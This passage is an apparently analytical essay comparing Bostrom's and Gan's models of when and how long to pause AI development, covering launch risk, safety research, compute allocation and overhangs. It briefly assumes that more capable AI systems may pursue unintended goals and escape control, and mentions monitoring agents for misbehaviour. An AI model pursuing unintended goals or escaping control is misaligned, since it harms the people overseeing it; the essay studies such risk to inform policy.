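or immediately if this is negative. Substituting t* back into q gives the risk at launch:

q = (μ₀ − μ₁)/(μ₀ + g).

This is Binder's rule with individual mortality replacing the background hazard, plus a small correction because people who survive the launch still die eventually. The replacement matters because, with g at 10 percent, increasing b from 0.1 to 2.5 percent a year raises the acceptable launch risk from 1 to 20 percent.

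### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculates, with the acceptable launch risk from the formula above. A reader who recalculated Bostrom's figures found that one delay, misprinted as 14.3 years, should be 31.4, and the table uses the corrected value.

| Safety progress per year | Acceptable launch risk | Delay if q₀ = 20% | Delay if q₀ = 50% | Delay if q₀ = 95% |
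|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93.4% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

In the column for an initial risk of 50 percent, if progress is 1 percent a year, a year's wait adds half a percentage point to the chance of success. The 2.5 percent of people who die during that year outweigh this proportional gain of 1 percent, so the launch should happen at once. At 10 percent progress, the proportional gain starts at 10 percent, and waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 18.6 percent. At 99 percent progress, it is worth waiting for a much lower risk, but researchers reach that level within a year. The longest delay in this column, about 9.6 years, occurs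 when progress is roughly 8 percent a year.

Binder's rule has a similar form but justifies waiting at much slower rates of safety progress. At an initial risk of 20 percent and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, some waiting is worthwhile if safety improves by more than 0.4 percent a year. In Bostrom's model the threshold is about 9 percent. The difference is starkest with McAleese's guesses of a 50 percent risk that falls by one percentage point a year. Someone minimising the chance of catastrophe would then wait the full 50 years, while someone maximising the life expectancy of people alive today would not wait at all.

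Bostrom's delays also depend on how people value their own future years. With an initial risk of 50 percent and 1 percent progress a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. Discounting future years at 3 percent annually makes centuries of extra life worth much less and raises the best delay to 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay drops back to zero. If, in addition, each further year of life adds less value than the one before, it is 4.4 years. All of these assumptions about a person's preferences are defensible, and none of them changes the danger of the launch.

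### Life expectancy and the probability of catastrophe

Bostrom's model maximises the life expectancy of people alive now, an aim that can conflict badly with minimising the probability of catastrophe. An example of this conflict again assumes an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, with a background hazard to humanity of 0.1 percent.

| | Launch after 8 months | Launch after 30 years |
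|---|---|---|
| Launch risk | 18.6% | about 1% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 81% | 96% |
| Life expectancy of people alive now | 1,121 years | about 676 years |

The longer wait is far safer for humanity, but 53 percent of the people alive at the start die before the launch. Those deaths are a real loss, though they don't count toward P, because humanity continues when people die of old age. If the model is to show how a pause changes P, b has to be the hazard of an irreversible disaster, and 2.5 percent a year is not an estimate of that hazard.

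Bostrom acknowledges this restriction in a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that he had planned a second analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside for length and may never write it. The paper itself cites his 2003 finding that, from an impersonal point of view that counts future generations, even very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk.

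A reader in the forum discussion pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows q to stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people. The survivors in the second case could rebuild, but most people would still find such a launch monstrous. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a risk like this "acceptable" would be misleading.

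### Objections to the framing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts the model's arithmetic but objects that it leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it measures well-being when it should also respect preferences. He suggests that an average person, asked what risk of death in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would give an answer nowhere near 95 percent, or even 1 percent. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

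Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the forum discussion, noting that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he regards the narrow view as only one component of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it useful to work out each component separately. He added that concern for relatives can also give people a reason to want an earlier launch, if their parents are ageing.

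Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the view too implausible to be worth working out. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in distant millennia, so the view is closer to actual policy than its opposite. Habryka granted that people care less about the future than about the present, but said this was very different from not caring whether humanity ends.

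A rough calculation by another commenter suggests that the dispute need not be fully settled, because even a fairly weak concern for future generations restores much of the case for waiting. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations, then with an initial risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress a year, the delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, and life expectancy is still about 1,008 years. Under Bostrom's formulas, the launch risk after 11 years is about 6 percent, a third of its level after 8 months.

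Häggström and Kulveit also worry about how others will use the paper. Both call it a motte-and-bailey, an argument in which someone advances a bold claim (here, that the world should hurry) but retreats under challenge to a modest one (that hurrying follows from certain premises). Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that such misuse was plausible. The risk is real, since a line like "97 percent is acceptable" is easy to quote without its premises. But this criticism concerns the paper's presentation and does not affect its formula.

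Repeating the calculation each year would not prolong the delay for ever if mortality is constant and progress is steady. Under those conditions, the formula gives a fixed level of risk at which to launch, and the remaining wait shrinks as q approaches that level. Another commenter had suspected that the delay would never end, because new births keep the average person's remaining life at about 40 years.

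Other forum replies challenged the assumption that only superintelligence can extend life. Better medicine, perhaps helped by narrower AI systems, might slow ageing without it, and some commenters proposed cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The objection matters because the model's short delays result almost entirely from the 2.5 percent mortality rate. If medicine cut mortality by 90 percent, the acceptable launch risk at 10 percent progress would fall from 18.6 to 1.7 percent, and the delay for an initial launch risk of 20 percent would grow from 8 months to nearly 24 years.

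Bostrom agrees with the direction of this effect, and gives a similar example in which a foreseeable fall in mortality makes a 50-year delay attractive. He is less hopeful about the means, because progress against ageing has been slow and few people have signed up for cryonics even though it may already work. One commenter complained that Bostrom treats life extension as a side case and never says how likely it is. This criticism is fair, since his model is so sensitive to life extension.

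Bostrom does not derive a policy from these figures. Nobody controls the launch date as the models assume, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards the capability for superintelligence and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because he expects safety research to go fastest once the system exists.

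## Safety research during a pause and the best time to begin

Developers will probably reach superintelligence through a series of increasingly powerful systems, any of which could go wrong, rather than through a single launch. A pause could therefore begin at any point in the series. When it begins determines how dangerous the current system is during the pause and how much future risk remains for safety research to reduce.

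### Danger along a path

Gan models this path in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Capability F rises from 0 to 1, and the hazard rate is

λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × exp(−Z).

The bracket contains the state hazard and the step hazard, as before. Z is the developer's stock of safety knowledge, which includes methods for aligning AI systems, testing them and seeing what happens inside them. Gan measures this knowledge by the protection it gives, so adding ln 2 (about 0.693) to Z halves the hazard. In the basic model, knowledge never goes out of date, so whatever researchers learn from today's system protects equally well against every later one.

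Gan's full-speed scenario is an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. During the takeoff, computing power grows eightfold, and AI becomes ten times as fast at research for the same computing power. Development is therefore 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. Each unit of capability also carries nine times as much hazard by the end, even after accounting for the safety knowledge gained during the takeoff.

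Together these two factors raise the hazard rate from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month. At the higher rate, the probability of a catastrophe within a month is about 70 percent. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. Gan built this concentration into the scenario, reasoning that more capable systems are more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control.

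### What a pause adds and what it removes

Suppose the developer pauses for a time D. When the pause begins, the system on hold has a hazard of w a month. All of this is state hazard, because nobody is building a stronger system. Safety research continues and adds m to the stock of knowledge each month. After u months the hazard has fallen to w × exp(−mu), so the exposure over the whole pause is

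E = ∫₀ᴰ w exp(−mu) du = w × (1 − exp(−mD))/m.

Development then resumes along the same path and at the same pace, but with mD more safety knowledge at every point. (This sets aside any computing power that accumulates during the pause and speeds up what follows.) All the later hazard shrinks by the same factor:

r = exp(−mD).

A pause changes H by E − (1 − r)A, where A is the hazard still ahead. Substituting for E and r gives

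change in H = −[(1 − exp(−mD))/m] × (mA − w).

This is Gan's Proposition 4. The fraction in square brackets is always positive, so the pause lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe if mA is larger than w, and raises it if mA is smaller. An extra month of research removes a proportion m of the hazard ahead, a reduction of mA, but the extra month with the present system adds a hazard of w. If research achieves nothing, m is zero, the fraction becomes D, and the pause adds wD to the cumulative hazard.

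The condition can also be written as m > w/A, which shows how productive safety research has to be. At the start of the scenario, w is 0.00235 and A is 1.386, so research needs to remove only 0.17 percent of the later hazard each month. By month 15.1, when capability reaches its halfway point, research needs to remove about 5 percent a month.

If the first month of a pause lowers the total probability of catastrophe, so does every further month, though each by less than the one before. The earlier result that a long enough pause always raises the total assumed a constant hazard while waiting. Here, research also makes the system on hold safer, so the exposure during the pause can never exceed w/m. At the start of the scenario that limit is 0.027, so the exposure from even an endless pause would add less than 3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe.

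The formula assumes that research stays equally productive forever, which is hard to believe. Once researchers run out of useful ideas, the hazard of the system on hold stops falling, and exposure again grows with each month. The formula is therefore more trustworthy for pauses of about a year than for pauses of decades.

### A year's pause at the start

Gan works through a 12-month pause at the beginning of the scenario. Safety research keeps its usual share of computing power, and m is 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Over 12 months this gives r = exp(−1.033) = 0.356, which reduces the later hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Exposure during the pause adds 0.018, for a new total of 0.511. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 75 to 40 percent.

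The formula gives the same answer. The fraction (1 − exp(−mD))/m, which Gan interprets as the number of effective months in the pause, is 7.48, and mA − w is 0.117. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.875.

The 40 percent figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that policy as equivalent to a year's pause at the start and chooses the value of m that produces 40 percent, so the figure is an input to the calculation rather than a finding about pauses. The example shows how the formula works and what one group's judgments would imply about safety research if the two policies were equivalent.

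Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so other values of m deserve as much attention as the fitted one. If the probability of catastrophe without a pause stays at 75 percent, the same pause lowers it to 17 percent when m is double the fitted value, 57 percent when m is half, and 67 percent when m is a quarter. If research removes no hazard, the pause raises the probability slightly, to 75.7 percent.

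### Who gets the computing power

The learning rate m depends partly on what developers do with the computing power that a pause frees. In Gan's scenario, a developer normally uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, uses the same split and considers whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers makes their service worse but keeps the frontier advancing on schedule, while taking it from capability research slows the frontier. A pause that moves all the computing power for capability research to safety research is the extreme case of the latter.

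Such a pause raises the safety share from 5 to 55 percent. Learning speeds up by a factor of only 2.16 because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that half of normal learning comes from developers studying the models already in use, which needs no dedicated computing power. Even so, a one-year pause at the start would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 15 percent.

In the simplest pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, all computing power goes to customers. Learning then continues at half its usual rate, and the same year leaves a 57 percent chance of catastrophe. This result depends heavily on the assumption that half of learning needs no dedicated computing power. If all safety research needed it, m would be zero, and this kind of pause would only add exposure.

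An all-customer pause is easier to enforce because inspectors need to check only that no one uses computing power to train or improve models. Under a safety-research pause, they must also tell safety research from capability research, which can look much the same. Gan simulates both kinds of pause under ten sets of assumptions about safety research, choosing the best start date for each and letting computing power grow during the pause. The safety-research pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 to 68 percentage points, and the all-customer pause by 6 to 17. In the set where a fifth of safety computing power also advances capability, the safety-research pause lowers the probability by 49 points, compared with 55 in the main scenario. Letting some safety computing power advance capability therefore reduces the benefit of a pause much less than banning both kinds of research does.

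### Why earlier months are worth more

The value of a short pause, mA − w, changes as development proceeds. If safety research is equally productive throughout and has the same share of computing power during the pause as outside it, the rate of change is

d(mA − w)/dt = −[h′(F) + m × k(F)] × (dF/dt) × exp(−Z).

Here h′(F) is the increase in state hazard per unit of capability. The formula gives two reasons to start early. As capability rises, the system on hold becomes more dangerous, so waiting is riskier. A later start also means that more steps have already been taken, and new knowledge can no longer make those steps safer. As long as state hazard does not fall with capability, both terms make a later pause less valuable.

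In the scenario, the first month of a pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 if safety research keeps getting its usual 5 percent of computing power. The reduction falls to zero for a pause that begins at month 15.9, and any later pause raises the total. That turning point moves to month 16.7 if the freed computing power goes to safety research, and to month 14.8 if it all goes to customers.

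The table applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month pause at various start dates. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Pause begins in month | Hazard of standing still, per month | Catastrophe ever, if freed computing goes to safety research | If safety research keeps its 5 percent | If all computing goes to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 14.8% | 40.0% | 57.2% |
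| 6 | 0.005 | 19.1% | 42.8% | 59.0% |
| 12 | 0.018 | 31.2% | 51.7% | 65.2% |
| 15 | 0.051 | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.4% |
| 16 | 0.088 | 62.9% | 76.6% | 84.1% |
| 17 | 0.183 | 81.3% | 90.2% | 94.1% |

Starting six months late raises the probability of catastrophe by only two to four percentage points, but delaying the same pause from month 15 to month 17 turns it from useful to harmful or, if it sends everything to customers, from slightly harmful to disastrous. In practice, nobody would know the month so precisely. A government that aimed for month 15 but took two months longer than planned to reach agreement would do far more damage than one that started half a year too early.

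The table also shows how much the use of computing power matters. A pause devoted to safety research that starts in month 12 leaves less danger than a pause that starts at the beginning but uses all computing power to serve customers.

### When waiting makes a pause more valuable

The case for starting a pause early depends on two doubtful assumptions: that safety research is as productive on weak systems as on strong ones, and that its results last. Stronger models may be better research assistants and may teach researchers more when studied, and methods that work on today's systems may fail on very different successors. Amodei argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

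Gan therefore allows knowledge to fade as capability advances. Of the knowledge gained at capability F₁, the fraction that is still useful at a higher capability F₂ is

R = exp(−d × (F₂ − F₁)).

With d = ln 2, half of what researchers learn at the start survives to the end of the path. A later pause is better than an earlier one if its extra protection for the remaining path exceeds the protection lost between the two starting points plus any increase in exposure during the pause.

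Gan compares four cases in which a 12-month pause moves all capability research into safety research. In each case, the probability of catastrophe without the pause is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of the path | Early knowledge that survives | Best start | Fall in probability if the pause starts at once | Fall if it starts at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | 100% | month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
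| Three times as high | 100% | month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | 50% | month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | 50% | month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Rising productivity alone does not change the best time to begin the pause, and fading knowledge alone shifts it by two months for a gain of 0.03 points. Waiting helps noticeably only when both occur. By month 9.2 capability has reached about 0.18, so research is 22 percent more productive than at the start, and its results fade less before the dangerous systems arrive. At any later point on the path, the delayed pause provides 39 percent more usable knowledge than an immediate one. Waiting also gives up little, because in the main scenario only about 6 percent of the hazard comes before that month.

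The gain is still modest. Starting at the best time leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for starting immediately. Fading reduces the benefit of even the best-timed pause by about 12 to 16 percentage points, which is more than the loss from starting too early.

A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting. Gan repeats the comparison with a 36-month path that has the same total risk. If knowledge lasts, an immediate pause is still best. If half of it fades, the best start moves to month 21.3, and waiting gains about one point. If productivity also triples, the best start is month 26.1, and the gain is 6.2 points.

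Legal limits on monthly risk can also affect the timing. The AI Futures Project suggests a cap of 1 percent per company per month as an example. A developer would have to stay below such a cap at all times, so a pause would have to begin before the cap is exceeded. Gan tests several caps for the case in which knowledge fades and productivity rises. With a combined cap of 0.15 a month for all companies, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. If the pause starts earlier, too much knowledge fades for the final systems to stay under the cap. The best permitted pause leaves a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, five percentage points more than the best pause without a cap.

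A cap of 0.0492 a month on the combined hazard, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, is closer to the AI Futures Project's example. No 12-month pause of this kind can meet that cap, because even a pause that began immediately would have to last 35.5 months. The developer could still comply by devoting more computing power to safety both during and after the pause. But a rule about the monthly hazard may favour a pause that lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe less.

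### Pausing once the real system exists

Bostrom recommends a much later pause, based on a more realistic, multi-phase version of the timing model. In the first phase, full AGI (AI with human-level general abilities, which Bostrom does not separate sharply from superintelligence) does not yet exist, so researchers can study only its predecessors. Safety progress is moderate because they don't know which design will matter. Once developers have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions, build oversight into it and use its abilities to speed up safety research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall".

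The burst of safety progress does not last, because researchers solve the easiest problems first. In Bostrom's illustrative numbers, the risk of a failed launch falls at 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent for the five years after that, and at 2 percent from then on. The risk therefore falls by 30 percent in the first 3.6 months and by a quarter of what is left in the following year. At the 5 percent rate, it falls by 23 percent of the remainder over the next five years.

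The table gives the best pause length, counted from the moment the system exists. The columns show the risk of launching such a system today. Safety progress is 5 percent a year both before the system exists and during the five-year phase.

| Time until the system exists | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
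| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | none | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of these pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom's assumed rate of progress drops at those points. The exact lengths therefore matter little, but the pattern shows that if progress comes mostly in a burst, it makes sense to wait for the burst to end and launch soon afterwards.

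Bostrom also considers decision-makers who can bring the real system forward. In many cases he advises them to do so and then pause before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk is 50 percent today and the system is five years away, the best plan in the model is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch five years earlier than a pause on the normal schedule would allow.

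A pause at this stage can also help researchers learn how dangerous the new system is. In another version of the model, the system's risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, all equally likely at first. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another 20 percent, and a system with risk q fails the test with probability q. Under these assumptions, the first test comes after about two months, when the average risk is 40 percent. Passing lowers the estimated average risk to 24 percent, and failing raises it to 64 percent.

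The best policy then has no fixed launch date. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. These tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, and they help only if developers are willing to act on a bad result. Gan's pauses have a fixed length, so they lack this benefit.

### What separates early from late

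The danger comes at different times in the two models. In Gan's scenario, it comes while developers are building and running a series of systems, and it ends when the last one is complete. A pause at that point could only add exposure, because no hazard remains. In Bostrom's model, all the danger from AI comes from launching the system and none from building it, so a pause just before deployment would precede all of that danger. Whether an early or late pause is better therefore depends largely on whether an AI system can cause a catastrophe before its developers deliberately release it.

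How dangerous the system is while on hold matters for the same reason. Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falling at Bostrom's fastest rate of 70 percent a year. Under the stopping rule for a single launch, waiting is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 2.5 percent a month to the hazard. Near the end of Gan's path, the state hazard is about 60 percent a month. Bostrom considers that near-AGI systems might make the wait more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, but the case he calculates only doubles ordinary mortality, which adds 0.2 percent a month. When the launch risk is 20 percent and the system already exists, even this small increase shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months.

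Gan's figure is for a system in use, and developers who keep a system under strict control in the laboratory might face much less danger. A late pause depends on developers being able to control the most capable system ever built before they know whether it is safe.

The models also differ greatly in how much safety research speeds up. In Gan's most favourable case for waiting, it becomes three times as productive over the whole path. In Bostrom's model, annual progress jumps from 5 to 70 percent when the real system appears, a more than twentyfold increase in the underlying rate. If developers can pause only once, for a few months, a jump that large is a strong reason to save the pause for the end, provided that the system on hold is safe enough.

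There is some reason to expect a jump. *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, describes automated alignment research as a great help in making safety progress fast enough. But an AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, which may be easier to automate because progress is easier to measure. The essay also argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the next generation of systems will be safe. This suggests several shorter pauses along the way, an option that neither model includes.

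The advice to hurry before the pause, and to keep the pause short, comes from Bostrom's focus on the lives of people alive now. In the example with a 50 percent risk and five years to go, keeping to the normal schedule and then pausing for 1.3 years would reduce the launch risk to 20 percent, while building the system at once and pausing for the same time would reduce it to 26 percent. Building at once spares people five years in which they might die before the launch, but it exposes humanity to a higher risk of catastrophe.

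Someone who cares only about the eventual probability of catastrophe would reject that exchange. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the stopping rule gives a pause of about 66 years after the system arrives, by which time the launch risk is 4.7 percent. Skipping the early years would also make no sense, because each one cuts the risk by 5 percent, which would take two and a half years at the final rate of 2 percent a year. Bostrom's burst is a reason to include a late pause whatever the aim, but the case for hurrying and keeping the pause short comes from counting individual deaths.

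There are political arguments for pausing early and for pausing late. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. Supporters of an early pause reply that stopping will be harder once AI reaches human level, because it will be so profitable, and that secret research will be harder to detect once a small team can do the work of a large one. However, job losses could turn the public against AI and make a later pause easier to agree on.

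One of these disagreements can be tested now. Developers release new models often enough for researchers to check how well safety methods from one generation work on the next. If the methods carry over with little loss, early research also reduces the risk from later models, and the case for delaying a pause weakens. If each generation needs new methods, a year of research on today's models may do little to reduce the risk from the systems that account for most of the danger. These tests would provide weaker evidence about the final systems, which may differ from today's models far more than today's models differ from each other.

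## Faster or slower development after the pause

Gan's formula for the value of a pause assumes that development resumes at its old pace. But chip factories and data-centre builders may keep working during the pause, and developers could then progress faster than they did before it. Regulation could also slow them down. Either change would alter r, the multiplier on the postponed hazard, even if safety research achieved nothing.

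### Adding up danger by capability

To see the effect of pace, add up the danger over levels of capability instead of over months. With v for the pace of development, dF/dt, and leaving aside any protection from safety knowledge, Gan's hazard formula becomes

H = ∫ [h(F)/v + k(F)] dF,

where the integral runs from the present level of capability to the final one. Doubling the pace halves the state part and leaves the step part unchanged.

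If half of the later hazard is state hazard and development resumes at twice its old pace, r = 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. If it resumes at half the old pace, r = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Under this formula, faster development is always safer unless the extra time from slower development brings extra safety knowledge.

Many people find it hard to believe that faster growth could make extinction less likely. One commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum post about a model in which growth compresses the hazard curve, considered two extreme cases. If growth stopped for a thousand years, the hazard would stay constant in the model, but the commenter expected it to drop almost to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. If growth jumped instantly to its end point, extinction would be very unlikely in the model, but the commenter expected the jump itself to be very risky.

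Step hazard answers part of this objection, because risk stops accumulating when development stops, and a leap still carries the risk of every step in it. But under step hazard, a leap is no riskier than the same steps taken slowly, and the commenter's intuition seems to be that a leap is riskier.

### The exponent ζ

The power to which Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise the pace, ζ (zeta), allows for this. If c(F) is the danger at each level of capability, then λ = c(F) × v^ζ, and adding up over capability gives

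H = ∫ c(F) × v^(ζ−1) dF.

Crossing an interval n times as fast therefore multiplies its hazard by n^(ζ−1).

| ζ | Hazard if crossed twice as fast | Hazard if crossed half as fast | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 0.5 | × 2 | The danger comes from having the systems, however they arrived |
| 0.5 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 | New systems are dangerous, but one safeguard can cover several at once |
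| 1 | × 1 | × 1 | Each new system has its own risk, whatever else is happening |
| 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | Systems that arrive close together escape some of the checks |
| 2 | × 2 | × 0.5 | The risk of each new system is proportional to the pace |

The main argument for ζ above 1 is that checking takes time. If a laboratory needs three months to find out what a new model can do but finishes the successor after two, it has built the successor without that information. By the same reasoning, ζ may vary, staying close to 1 while assessors keep up and rising well above 1 once they fall behind, which is roughly what the AI Futures Project expects late in a takeoff.

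Shared safeguards are a reason for a lower value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Similarly, a system that watches all of a company's AI agents for signs of misbehaviour is more of a shared safeguard than a safety evaluation of one model.

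A government's response can also make faster progress safer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner gives up more consumption for safety when the danger rises. Once those sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total hazard if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the sacrifices reduce the hazard and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, the values in one of their simulations, the threshold is 5 instead of 1. They warn that their formula overstates how much a single sacrifice protects against many simultaneous experiments. It also assumes that policy adjusts immediately, which would be hard for legislatures during a takeoff that may last 18 months.

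### A safest pace

State hazard makes faster development safer, while a step hazard with ζ above 1 makes slower development safer. When both are present, the safest rate of growth can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state hazard. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, quotes a newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper on this point.

If the danger per unit of capability is h/v + k × v^(ζ−1), it is lowest when

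v^ζ = h/[(ζ − 1)k].

In the earlier example, capability rises from 0 to 1, the state hazard is 0.01 a month, and the step hazard is 0.2 if the climb takes 20 months. The table shows the total hazard for faster and slower climbs.

| Length of the climb | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 20 months | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40 months | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

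At ζ = 2 the safest climb takes 20 months, and at ζ = 1.5 it takes about 12.6 months. At ζ = 1 a faster climb is always better, so there is no safest pace. A pause that speeds up the later climb helps if development was slower than the safest pace and does harm if it was already faster. Which case applies depends on ζ and also on how the danger divides between h and k.

### What an overhang does

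An overhang is the stock of computing power and better algorithms that builds up during a pause and lets capability rise faster afterwards. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends.

In Gan's 18-month scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Developers who pause for a year at the start can therefore resume at twice their old pace. Their advantage shrinks as they progress, because they reach each later capability level fewer months behind schedule and so with less extra computing power. By the end, they are working 1.35 times as fast as they would have been at the same level without a pause. Development takes 11.2 months instead of 18, so they finish only 5.2 months late.

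Gan calculates how this changes the probability of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. The year of waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster climb subtracts 0.201, so the probability falls from 75 to 70.3 percent.

The pause lowers the total probability of catastrophe because it replaces time at dangerous capability levels with time at the safest one. After the pause, developers cross the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9. If every level carried the same state hazard, the pause would raise the total, because faster development afterward would recover only 6.8 of the 12 months. A pause that starts in month 12.8 or later also raises the total. The faster development removes about the same amount of risk whenever the pause starts, but by then the wait adds more. When Gan stretches the takeoff to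 36 months, a pause at the start lowers the total by only 2.3 points.

An overhang can thus make a pause safer, contrary to the usual worry. Gan points out that this depends on step hazard being proportional to pace (ζ = 1). If step hazard is proportional to the square of the pace (ζ = 2), and the total without a pause is still 75 percent, Gan's formulas give a rise of 2.7 points instead of the fall of 4.7. People who fear that a sudden jump would overwhelm the checks are in effect claiming that ζ is above 1, but in this scenario ζ would have to reach about 1.64 for the overhang to cancel the benefit of the faster climb.

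### Less time to learn on the way up

Even at ζ = 1, a sudden jump after a pause is worrying for another reason. Bostrom notes that the world will have had no chance to learn from living with weaker AI systems. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with time, so faster development leaves less time for learning. A year's pause at the start, followed by faster development, puts researchers a year ahead at the first level of capability but only 5.2 months ahead at the last. With safety research at its usual share, the pause reduces the final system's hazard by 36 percent, compared with 64 percent if development resumes at its old pace.

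The table applies Gan's formulas to a 12-month pause at the start, with ζ = 1. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in every row.

| Safety research | Catastrophe ever, if development resumes at its old pace | If developers use the overhang to go faster |
|---|---|---|
| Never achieves anything | 75.7% | 70.3% |
| Works, but all computing power goes to customers during the pause | 57.2% | 70.4% |
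| Works, and keeps its usual 5 percent of computing power | 40.0% | 51.9% |
| Works, and gets the computing power that the pause frees | 14.8% | 20.3% |

The overhang helps only in the first row. In the others, it reduces the pause's benefit by 5 to 13 percentage points. It does the most harm in the second row, where a year of learning at half speed adds six months' worth of safety knowledge, but the shorter period of development afterward loses 6.8 months' worth. So the final system is built with slightly less safety knowledge than if there had been no pause.

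Gan's model may understate the risk of faster development after a pause, because it assumes that a month of research on the first system can replace a month of experience with a later one. Some adaptation has to wait for the later system. Banks cannot practise defending themselves against agents that do not exist yet, and courts cannot rule on harms that nobody has suffered. If protection at each level of capability depends on experience with the level just below, a pause does nothing to make up for moving quickly through the intermediate levels.

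### A speed limit after the pause

Regulators could remove most of this problem by limiting the pace of development when it resumes. After a year, developers have four times as much computing power, so they can keep to their old path with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. They can use the rest for purposes other than increasing capability.

Gan calls this kind of policy "learn-then-replay". In its most cautious version, developers put all their computing power into safety research for a year, then follow their normal path a year late and put all the spare computing power into safety. This leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, but customers get no service until month 30. If safety research's share goes back to 5 percent after the first year and customers get the rest, the chance is 9 percent. The same growth in computing power that shortens the climb in the previous table provides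 the protection here, so an overhang does harm mainly when developers are free to use it for capability.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* makes a similar point about limits on the computing power used for training. If a limit is stable and hard to evade, it doesn't matter what laboratories would do without it. The danger is that a limit ends suddenly. This is a real possibility, because a government that abandons a pause under commercial or military pressure is unlikely to restrict the pace of development at the same time.

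Growing computing power also makes an international pause harder to maintain. In an example from Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped, but only 5.74 months by the end of the second year. The leader then has much less time to respond if the other country breaks the agreement.

### How large would the jump be?

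There is little historical evidence that a technology jumps ahead after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a LessWrong post, considers a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities during which hardware continues to improve. It looks for a similar jump in other technologies and concludes that there are no examples.

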